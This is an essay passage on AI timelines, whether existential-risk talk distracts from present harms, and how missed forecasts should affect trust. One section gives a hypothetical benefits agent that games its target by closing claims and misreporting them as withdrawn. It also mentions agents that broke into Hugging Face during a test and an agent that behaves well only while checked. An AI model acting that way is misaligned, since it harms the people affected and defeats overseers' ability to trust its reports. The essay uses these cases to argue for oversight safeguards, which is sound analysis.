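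In its November reports, METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

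On November 20, METR published a second report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), about time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

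*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts that month. If Sentinel is right, superhuman AI will come about 12 years after Etzioni's survey, in the range that 7.5% of his respondents chose. Sentinel may be forecasting something less capable than what Etzioni called superintelligence, and a forecast cannot prove earlier forecasters wrong. Still, the claim that superintelligence is "hundreds of years" away is now very hard to defend.

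The remaining argument is about what the measurements leave out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration since 2024 but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Training rewards success on tasks that a computer can grade, and benchmarks contain mostly the same kind of task, so benchmark progress could easily overstate progress on other tasks.

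Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, and a few months is a short period to establish a trend. His evidence is a good reason to doubt a date of 2027, but restoring the old objection would take much more. Even if AGI came in 2040, people who started preparing now would have 14 years, less than the 20 in the earlier calculation.

### Early AGI with slow effects

Someone can now accept short timelines for AGI and still see no emergency. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for this view in "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from using it rather than inventing it, so even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, the effects would arrive only as fast as hospitals, courts and companies adopted them. AI Futures Project quotes their argument at length and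 replies to it in "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology".

A review of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Where mistakes can cause serious harm, organisations have good reason to be slow to adopt new methods. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. AlphaZero, an AI system that teaches itself board games, needed only hours to outplay people at chess, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers had to make each stage safe before attempting the next.

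The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast a technology spreads. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Such figures include anyone who uses AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor had already responded to a similar statistic, that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, by pointing out that this use amounted to at most 3.5% of all working hours.

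The better reply is that AI companies can use their own models for research without waiting for other institutions to approve them. That research could produce far more capable systems even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly. The evidence from late 2026 fits both accounts so far, since METR found AI accelerating research at Anthropic while Todd found no large effect yet on economic output or employment. Some harms can also occur without wider adoption, as when agents taking part in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face.

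Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a more careful version of Ng's argument about wasted work. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They therefore recommend preparing for the next stage of AI and leaving whatever follows until later. The AI Futures Project guesses from this analogy that Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stage in 50 to 100 years, and argues that some preparation would be worthwhile even if it is that far away. It notes that people today wish earlier generations had built more houses and prescribed fewer antibiotics. These examples don't quite answer the argument, because earlier generations could have understood both problems, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mean technologies that nobody can yet describe.

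Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the whole disagreement is "secretly still mostly about timelines". In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she recalls that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Many sceptics now expect AGI within ten years, but think it will then take a very long time to transform the world. Most Americans in the Bryson Gillette survey similarly expected a long interval between expert-level and superhuman AI.

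Cotra illustrates the disagreement by supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields would make in each calendar year. On the fastest view, AI improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. On what forecasters call the slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years, after AI has also automated the factories that make its chips. She suspects that most sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or just to keep up its present pace.

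Many other disputes depend on the answer. If a six-month lead in AI gives one country weapons that are centuries ahead, that country could impose its will on all the others, whereas a modest speed-up would give it an ordinary advantage. Differing definitions of AGI add to the confusion. Cotra notes that people who predict the earliest dates often mean a milder kind of AGI, so the interval that follows looks longer than it would under a stricter definition.

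Cotra's account leaves out some of the disagreement. An AI that does science quickly could invent a virus capable of killing everyone, but whether it would use one depends on its goals or on the people directing it. Field's respondents who expect AI to remain a tool could accept her fastest scenario and still see little danger of losing control.

For people who accept the danger, though, the lead-time calculation now applies to the period between AGI and dangerous capabilities. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028 and researchers who can study the real system need five more years to make its successors safe. If dangerous capabilities take another 20 years to appear, the researchers will finish 15 years early, and Ng's complaint about working on an unknown machine will no longer apply. If those capabilities appear after six months, the researchers will be four and a half years late, and only work done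 before 2028 could have helped.

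## Whether talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm

Some people object to warnings about superintelligence no matter when it is predicted to arrive. They argue that talk of future catastrophe, such as politicians' meetings about extinction, draws attention from harms that are already happening. Software is helping police arrest the wrong people, and fraudsters are cloning voices. This distraction objection could be right even if the catastrophe is possible, since time and money are limited.

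### The case for the objection

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) present the position of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future risks could in theory complement each other. But they think this no longer holds under longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

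If a trillion people could live in the future, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as a million lost lives. A longtermist regulator with a small staff would therefore nearly always put preventing extinction ahead of preventing wrongful arrests. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are experts' guesses, unlike the frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses, and that rights and dignity can't be included in the calculation. They add that this way of thinking suits AI companies, because rules against discrimination would cost them money now. Superintelligence, they argue, doesn't threaten profits in the near term, because it will either stay under control or kill everyone.

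Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, argues that lawmakers and journalists listen to warnings of a machine takeover partly because decades of science fiction have made the story familiar. Preventing a takeover also sounds like something everyone can support, whereas limiting the power of AI companies sounds political. He considers most people in AI safety sincere, but he thinks their belief does harm of its own. An official who keeps hearing that today's systems are six to ten years from superhuman intelligence may trust one of them with a job it can't do.

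The claim that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harm implies three predictions: people who hear about extinction will worry less about present harms, the press and legislators will give those harms less attention, and money and expertise will move away from them. Each could be true without the others. For example, a voter may care about deepfakes as much as before while her senator neglects them to focus on superintelligence.

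### What people worry about after reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the prediction about individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

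Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

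Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms and benefits, how likely each one is within the next ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed these ratings:

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
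| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (May), not quite significant | +0.11, not significant |

(Significance here allows for the large number of tests, which makes it easier to find an effect by luck.)

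The headlines about catastrophe made catastrophe seem more possible, but they did not consistently make present harms seem less serious. In February, they even made AI seem more capable of causing present harms. That increase may have little to do with the mention of extinction, because the control group read nothing and any alarming article about AI might have done the same.

Only the May result, a fall of 0.42 on a ten-point scale, fits the objection. The June result makes a fall that large unlikely, since its margin of error runs from about −0.2 to +0.4. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16. The designs also differed, with each participant rating one randomly chosen statement of each kind in May and all the statements in June.

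In every group of the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They saw ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses as the most pressing, even after reading about existential threats. They rated existential harm less likely partly because the question covered only ten years. More surprisingly, they rated its impact about the same as that of immediate harm, though extinction would presumably be worse than bias or job losses. The scale stopped at 10, which may have left too little room to rate extinction above other serious harms, or the threat may not have seemed real enough for participants to think it through.

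These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about discrimination, at least in the minutes afterwards. But the participants could worry about both without giving anything up. Editors, committees and foundations have limited space, time and money, so they have to choose, and surveys of readers cannot show what they chose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding modestly, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

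### What newspapers cover

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to sort the harms described in 16,312 articles. About half the articles (50.6%) mentioned societal harms such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal harms such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, with a somewhat higher share in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

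Extinction had not come to dominate the news by late 2024. But these figures combine nearly three years of coverage, so they can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose. A supporter of the objection could also point out that environmental harms appeared in just 1.9% of articles, about a quarter as many as existential risks. The sample also ends almost two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the share of articles mentioning existential risks may have been far higher in the autumn of 2026.

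More recent evidence is indirect. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an OECD study of AI incidents in the media, which found growing coverage of synthetic media, child safety, fraud and cyberattacks, and disruption to jobs. If talk of extinction was growing at the same time, the press did not simply replace coverage of present harms with it. But the press might have covered present harms more without the talk of extinction. Researchers could test this by counting articles about, for example, facial recognition in the weeks before and after September 8, 2026, when Coxon's posts suddenly made extinction a leading story.

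### What legislators work on

Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that European politicians shifted their attention from present harms to future catastrophe. In 2021, he writes, the European Commission's documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of an open letter about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later she praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Kayser-Bril thinks the companies saw how well talk of extinction worked and kept using it.

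The order of events fits his account, but it also fits other explanations. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and a politician impressed by it could have become both more afraid of AI and more eager for Europe to have its own AI companies. The industry also had good reason to lobby against the Act, whatever anyone said about extinction. Better evidence would be a draft of the law or a record of a meeting showing that lawmakers replaced a rule about discrimination with one about superintelligence.

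Swoboda and colleagues try to separate cause from coincidence more systematically. They divide the objection into four effects that talk of existential risk is supposed to have. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would detract from work on present harms.

- More hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush of development then frightened people.
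- Executives who dominate policy debates. They are prominent, but so were executives in the tobacco and energy industries, who usually played risks down.
- Companies that talk about the future to avoid talking about the present. Evidence for this is thin. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called them unacceptable and Google took the feature offline.
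- Laws aimed at future systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They conclude that the objection is largely unsupported. It would be more accurate to say that its supporters have not shown a cause, because the counterexamples don't rule one out either. A legislature can pass ten bills on deepfakes and still lack time for an eleventh because of hearings on superintelligence. The veto is also weaker evidence than it was, since California adopted an AI safety law, SB 53, in September 2025. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

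In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed every report they could find from official AI committees in American states, 18 in all, and compared the risks in them with those in a large collection of research on AI risk. Discrimination came up in 61% of the reports, and inequality and worse jobs in 44%. About one in six mentioned cyberattacks or weapons. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, although 48% of the research documents did.

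The reports never mention superintelligence, so fear of it can hardly have pushed discrimination out of them. Optimism about AI may have done more to draw attention away from present harms. The committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and they listed no risks for agriculture. Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a motive for studying AI.

Washington may be different, because superintelligence gets far more attention there. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, paid for a fellowship that placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but to show distraction, Loi and colleagues would also need to know what Heinrich would have worked on otherwise.

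### Where money and researchers go

Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which expresses doubt that the arguments for existential risk are strong enough to justify so much interest, cites over $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute. But work on present harms also has wealthy funders. Almeida (2026), in *AI Ethics Grants*, reports half a billion dollars from ten foundations and says that funding for AI ethics, fairness and governance has never been larger. His figures are rough, and he writes for a website that helps people find grants. His list of ethics funding also includes $40 million from Open Philanthropy, so it is hard to separate ethics funding from safety funding.

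Spending on future AI risks takes money from work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025, of which 86% went to AI and 7% to biological risks, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Its purpose is to reduce global catastrophic risks, so if its advisers stopped worrying about AI, they would probably spend more on preventing pandemics rather than on checking hiring software for bias. A civil rights foundation that moved its grants from discrimination to superintelligence would be a much better example of distraction.

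Both causes also compete with a much better-funded AI industry. Migineishvili and colleagues put US private investment in AI at $100 billion in 2024 alone. Open Philanthropy's $336 million is about a third of 1% of that.

The best data on expertise come from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on AI safety, which includes long-term risks, or AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. The fields were almost equal in size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. The search left out preprints, which probably makes safety research look smaller than it is. Over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between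 the two fields.

Rare collaboration between ethics and safety researchers does not necessarily mean that either field is taking anything from the other. Roytburg and Miller did not track whether ethics researchers had switched to safety, or whether students were choosing safety when they would once have chosen ethics, either of which would be evidence of movement between the fields. They found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had touched on both subjects, so the fields are less separate than the collaboration figure suggests.

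### Whether the date matters

People who make the distraction objection usually put it in terms of time. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The words "long-term" and "present" make the choice look easy, because a long-term problem seems able to wait.

The contrast between future catastrophe and present harm depends on when superhuman AI is expected to arrive. If it arrives in about 2028, as the forecasting group Sentinel expects, it could come before a law that Congress begins writing in 2027 takes full effect. A sceptic who accepted that date could no longer call the risk long-term, but could still doubt that the risk is real. Salvaggio's main complaint, that the harms of biased systems are well documented while superintelligence is speculation, would be just as strong if the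 predicted date were next year.

Loi and colleagues' complaint about longtermism does not depend on the date either, but it applies to fewer people than they suggest. A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance comes to 8,000. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore give extinction a very high priority or a fairly low one, depending on a probability that nobody can measure. The dispute is mostly about the harm claim, which evidence about distraction can't settle.

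*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by scope and severity instead of by date, from harm to individuals, through a local power cut and an international disaster, to threats from which humanity could never recover. But it then uses this order to decide which risks need "immediate attention versus longer-term preparation", even though severity does not determine how soon a risk will arrive. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and the rest.

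### Poorly supervised agents

One reason to avoid such a boundary is that the same failure can do harm on very different scales. Suppose a city lets an AI agent handle housing benefit claims and tells it to clear the backlog. The agent can close files and write to claimants. It handles 5,000 claims a week, and two officials have time to check 50 of them. The agent finds that closing claims with a missing document is the quickest way to reduce the backlog, and it lists them as withdrawn in its weekly summary. Hundreds of families lose their rent money before a journalist works out why.

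This example does not require superintelligence. People gave a system a goal that left out something they cared about, gave it the power to act, and relied on its own account of what it had done. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were more capable and did damage outside the company running them. Kokotajlo warned the Senate of the same weakness in companies that hand AI research to much larger swarms of agents. The city can reopen the files and repay the families, but a company whose agents have trained a more powerful successor with goals of its own may be unable to undo that.

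Some safeguards would help in all three cases, such as records the agent can't alter, narrow permissions, and checks by someone who doesn't rely on its summaries. Roytburg and Miller note that ethics research on accountability and safety research on "scalable oversight" both address how people can reliably supervise complex systems. State governments are moving in this direction without mentioning superintelligence. Migineishvili and colleagues report that Illinois's committee recommended risk assessments throughout a system's life, and that Texas's wanted to require them for high-risk uses. But a rule that applies only once a system is in use could miss agents still in testing, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

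Some critics go further and argue that, since carelessness is behind the danger at every scale, reducing it is enough and nobody needs to study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study the worst cases to know which kinds of carelessness matter most. The benefits agent, for example, wrote misleading summaries but did not try to hide the closed files, so a random check would soon have exposed it. The same check would miss an agent that recognises when people are checking and behaves well until they stop. A city that had dealt only with the first kind of agent would have no reason to prepare for the second.

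Present harm can also make catastrophe more likely indirectly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how AI well short of superintelligence could affect existential risks from other sources. Loi and colleagues suggest a similar process, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, weaker democracies fail to coordinate, and the world then can't deal with an existential threat. They present it as a risk that longtermists neglect, but acknowledge that their suspicion of bias needs more research. If present harms do raise existential risk in this way, longtermists have their own reason to care about harms such as wrongful arrests.

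Some measures mainly address one kind of risk, such as correcting a facial recognition system that misidentifies Black women to prevent wrongful arrests, or screening orders for synthetic DNA to help stop an engineered virus. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be trade-offs, for example over how much effort to put into removing bias from training data. An agency with ten inspectors could reduce both kinds of risk by assigning some of them to supervise AI agents, but it would still have to decide what the rest should do.

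## What a missed prediction shows, and what it does to trust

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people who had expected a big step toward AGI were disappointed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, added a new argument to the distraction objection when he wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks went further and declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes both men and Stuart Russell, who says the case for worrying "isn't about imminence".

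Sacks and Krishnan spoke too soon, since they were reacting to one disappointing product rather than a missed date, and few forecasters had expected AGI by 2025. But if 2027 ends without AGI, people will make the same argument with better evidence, and anyone who remembers the title of AI 2027 will be able to cite it as an example.

### The risk that remains

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2050. She also thinks it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives. Her estimate of the risk by 2050 is 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%.

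When 2028 begins without AGI, she has to drop the 30 percentage points she gave to an earlier arrival and rescale the remaining 70, of which 50 were for 2028 to 2050 and 20 for later or never. The chance of arrival by 2050 is now 50/70, or about 71%, and the risk of catastrophe is about 7.1%, almost nine-tenths of the original risk.

Her estimate of the danger after 2027 has gone up. Before the miss, she put the chance of a catastrophe from AGI arriving between 2028 and 2050 at 5%, which allowed for the possibility that AGI would arrive earlier. Because it didn't, an arrival in those years is now more likely, and her estimate is 7.1%.

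The result changes if an early arrival, when safeguards are still poor, is twice as dangerous. With a 20% chance of catastrophe for arrivals by the end of 2027, the risk by 2050 starts at 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 11%. After the miss it is again about 7.1%, a drop of about a third.

If AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, a missed prediction lowers the risk only by making it more likely that AGI won't arrive by 2050. If an early arrival is more dangerous, the miss also rules out the most dangerous years, which accounted for 6 of the original 11 percentage points of risk. The risk after the miss is the same in both cases because both versions of the forecast use the same assumptions for arrivals after 2027.

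People who mainly feared a lack of time therefore have the most reason to be relieved when a predicted date passes. "Thank God we have more time," the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish told Obsolete. But if companies spend the extra years racing and the chance of catastrophe stays at 20%, the risk after the date passes is about 14%, higher than before.

### How far to trust the forecaster afterwards

These calculations take the forecast at face value, but a miss is also evidence about the forecaster. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that the forecaster's model is sound, so that AGI really did have a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Otherwise the model is much too aggressive, and the true chance was 2%. If the model is sound, there was a 70% chance of a miss, and if it is too aggressive, there was a 98% chance. After a miss, the probability that the model is sound is:

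(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.35 / 0.84 = about 42%

The listener has only slightly less confidence in the forecaster than before. If the forecaster had said 90%, a sound model would have had only a 10% chance of missing, and the same calculation would lower the listener's confidence to about 9%.

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2027, according to the forecaster | Probability that the model is sound, if AGI does not arrive | Probability that the model is sound, if AGI arrives |
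|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 94% |
| 60% | 29% | 97% |
| 90% | 9% | 98% |

A forecaster who says 90% gains hardly any more from being right than one who says 30%, and loses far more from being wrong. About seven missed forecasts at 30%, each for a new period, would do as much damage as one at 90%. Overstating confidence in a date is therefore a poor way to build a reputation, though it may get more attention. If a forecaster says "30% by the end of 2027" and people remember it as "AGI in 2027", a miss will undeservedly lose her as much trust as if she had been nearly certain.

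Doubts about the forecaster lower the listener's estimate of the risk a little further. Suppose that, if the model is too aggressive, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 instead of 80%. The listener then starts with a risk of 6%, which falls to 5.2% after the miss. If the forecaster had said 90% by 2027 and 98% by 2050, the risk would fall from 6.9% to 4.3%. Even after such a confident forecast fails, more than half of the estimated risk remains, because a listener who stops believing in 2027 usually comes to believe in a later date.

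### Sixty years of early dates

Given how earlier forecasts turned out, a listener might reasonably start by assuming that a new one is more likely to be wrong than right. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, and 15 of those years had already passed without human-level AI. Gaps of 50 years between predictions were common, and just over a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

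Predicting that AI will arrive in twenty years is convenient for a forecaster, who can claim to work on something that will soon matter and will probably have changed jobs or retired before anyone can prove her wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

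There were reasons to expect bad forecasts even before looking at the data. Experts do best on repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts human-level AI does it a few times in a career and gets no feedback. Many of the predictions also assumed that human-level AI would arrive once computers were as powerful as the brain, without showing that it wouldn't also require new ideas. People are fairly good at estimating how long hard work will take, but bad at estimating when somebody will have an idea.

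Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and it was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, so Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

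| Who made the prediction | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it soon.

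All fifteen predictions of human-level AI for years before 2012 had to be wrong, because nobody had built it by then. Predictions of powered flight had an equally bad record until the Wright brothers flew in 1903. A prediction that human-level AI is at least a century away can't be proved wrong until someone builds it. The record therefore contains only predictions that were too early. Todd's check of forecasts against recent progress found mostly the opposite error, with progress coming sooner than forecast.

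A forecast can also be wrong only about the date. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a short conversation. Language models can now do this, a couple of decades later than he predicted.

Armstrong and Sotala put dates in a different category from claims about how AI would behave, such as Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems of many designs would develop potentially dangerous tendencies. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his argument as a case study. The fifteen missed dates are no evidence against it, because it doesn't depend on a date.

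### When a miss does count against the danger

All the calculations so far keep the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once it arrives unchanged. That chance should change if the predicted date and the predicted danger rest on the same reasoning. Many people who expect AGI soon think that AI will rapidly improve itself, and many of them fear it because rapid improvement would leave no time to correct mistakes.

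Suppose that AGI is certain to arrive eventually and that there is a 50% chance that AI can improve itself quickly. If it can, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it can't, those chances are 10% and 2%. Overall, this gives a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and a 10% chance of catastrophe. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance that AI can improve itself quickly falls from 50% to 36%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 7.7%, even though AGI is still certain to arrive. Someone whose main fear is an engineered virus would have no reason to lower her estimate, because her argument doesn't depend on self-improvement.

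A missed prediction also matters to people who accept the danger on someone else's authority. Few listeners can evaluate arguments about how AI systems acquire goals, so they rely on whether the speaker seems to know the subject. Imagine a listener who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the forecaster's judgment is good and 2% if it isn't. She thinks the two are equally likely, so her estimate is 6%. Suppose she also assumes that a forecaster with good judgment gives accurate probabilities, and that one with bad judgment is certain to miss. If the date passes without the predicted event, her estimate falls to 5.3% if the forecaster had given the event a 30% chance, and to 2.7% if the forecaster had given it a 90% chance.

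Repeated misses lower trust further. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* objects that some well-known people who now give early dates also gave early dates in the past and were wrong. That is a fair reason to discount their new dates, but a weaker reason to discount what they say about the danger, because someone who misjudges the speed of research can still be good at spotting flaws in a safety plan. A listener who has examined the argument herself has even less reason to care who made it.

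The most serious case is a person who treats no outcome as evidence against her view. *Consider chilling out in 2028* predicts that people worried about AI will say in 2028 that timelines are a little longer than they thought, but that AGI is still imminent. It compares this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever.

After one miss, "a little longer than we thought" can be exactly the right response. If the forecaster had said 30%, a listener's confidence in her should only have fallen from 50% to 42%. But if she gives AGI a 30% chance in each new two-year period and it keeps not arriving, the listener's confidence should be down to 27% after six years and 16% after ten.

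### Which assumption failed

Forecasters who miss usually have an explanation, such as a shortage of chips or a new law, and it can be hard to tell an honest explanation from an excuse. Scientists have the same problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction out of it, a physicist also has to make auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine later went further and argued that a person can keep any belief, whatever happens, by changing enough of her other beliefs.

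Astronomy has an example of each outcome. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune very close to that spot. Mercury was also straying from its predicted path, so Le Verrier tried the same solution and proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

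Le Verrier was equally reasonable both times, and nobody could have known from the first calculation alone which repair would work. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging repairs by what they lead to. He called a research programme progressive if its repairs predict new facts that turn out to be true, such as Neptune's existence, and degenerating if they only explain away failures afterwards.

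A forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as that companies can keep buying enough chips and that the recent trend continues. The AI Futures Project stated one explicitly in November 2026, that there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments impose a long pause in early 2027 and no AGI appears, the miss will be almost no evidence of how fast AI would otherwise have improved. But if a forecaster can call any minor regulation a slowdown, she can excuse any miss, so she would have to say in advance roughly how large a slowdown would void the forecast.

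Lakatos's standard also applies after a missed prediction. Suppose a forecaster blames the miss on a lack of tasks that a computer can grade automatically. Her explanation implies that AI will keep improving quickly at mathematics and programming, where such tasks are plentiful, and slowly at jobs such as managing people. Anyone can check this within a year or two. If she only moves the date back two years and predicts nothing else, then by Lakatos's standard she is just protecting her theory from the failed prediction.

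Duhem's point also explains why a missed prediction often isn't evidence against the claim about harm. A failed prediction casts doubt on the assumptions behind it. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend in how long AI can work alone assumes nothing about whether AI will have dangerous goals, so the failure of her forecast can't show that AI won't have them.

### Whether anything could count against the harm claim

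If a missed date can't refute the harm claim, critics may fairly ask what could. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's version of this complaint. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also sees a contradiction in an AI clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule could send it off course. That part of his argument fails, because being good at achieving a goal doesn't ensure that the goal is a good one, as clever fraudsters show.

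Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more careful case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. The book's main claim is that current training methods give AI systems alien goals, and Barnett and his coauthors think a theory of how training works ought to predict something about existing systems. They don't ask for evidence from an unfriendly superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

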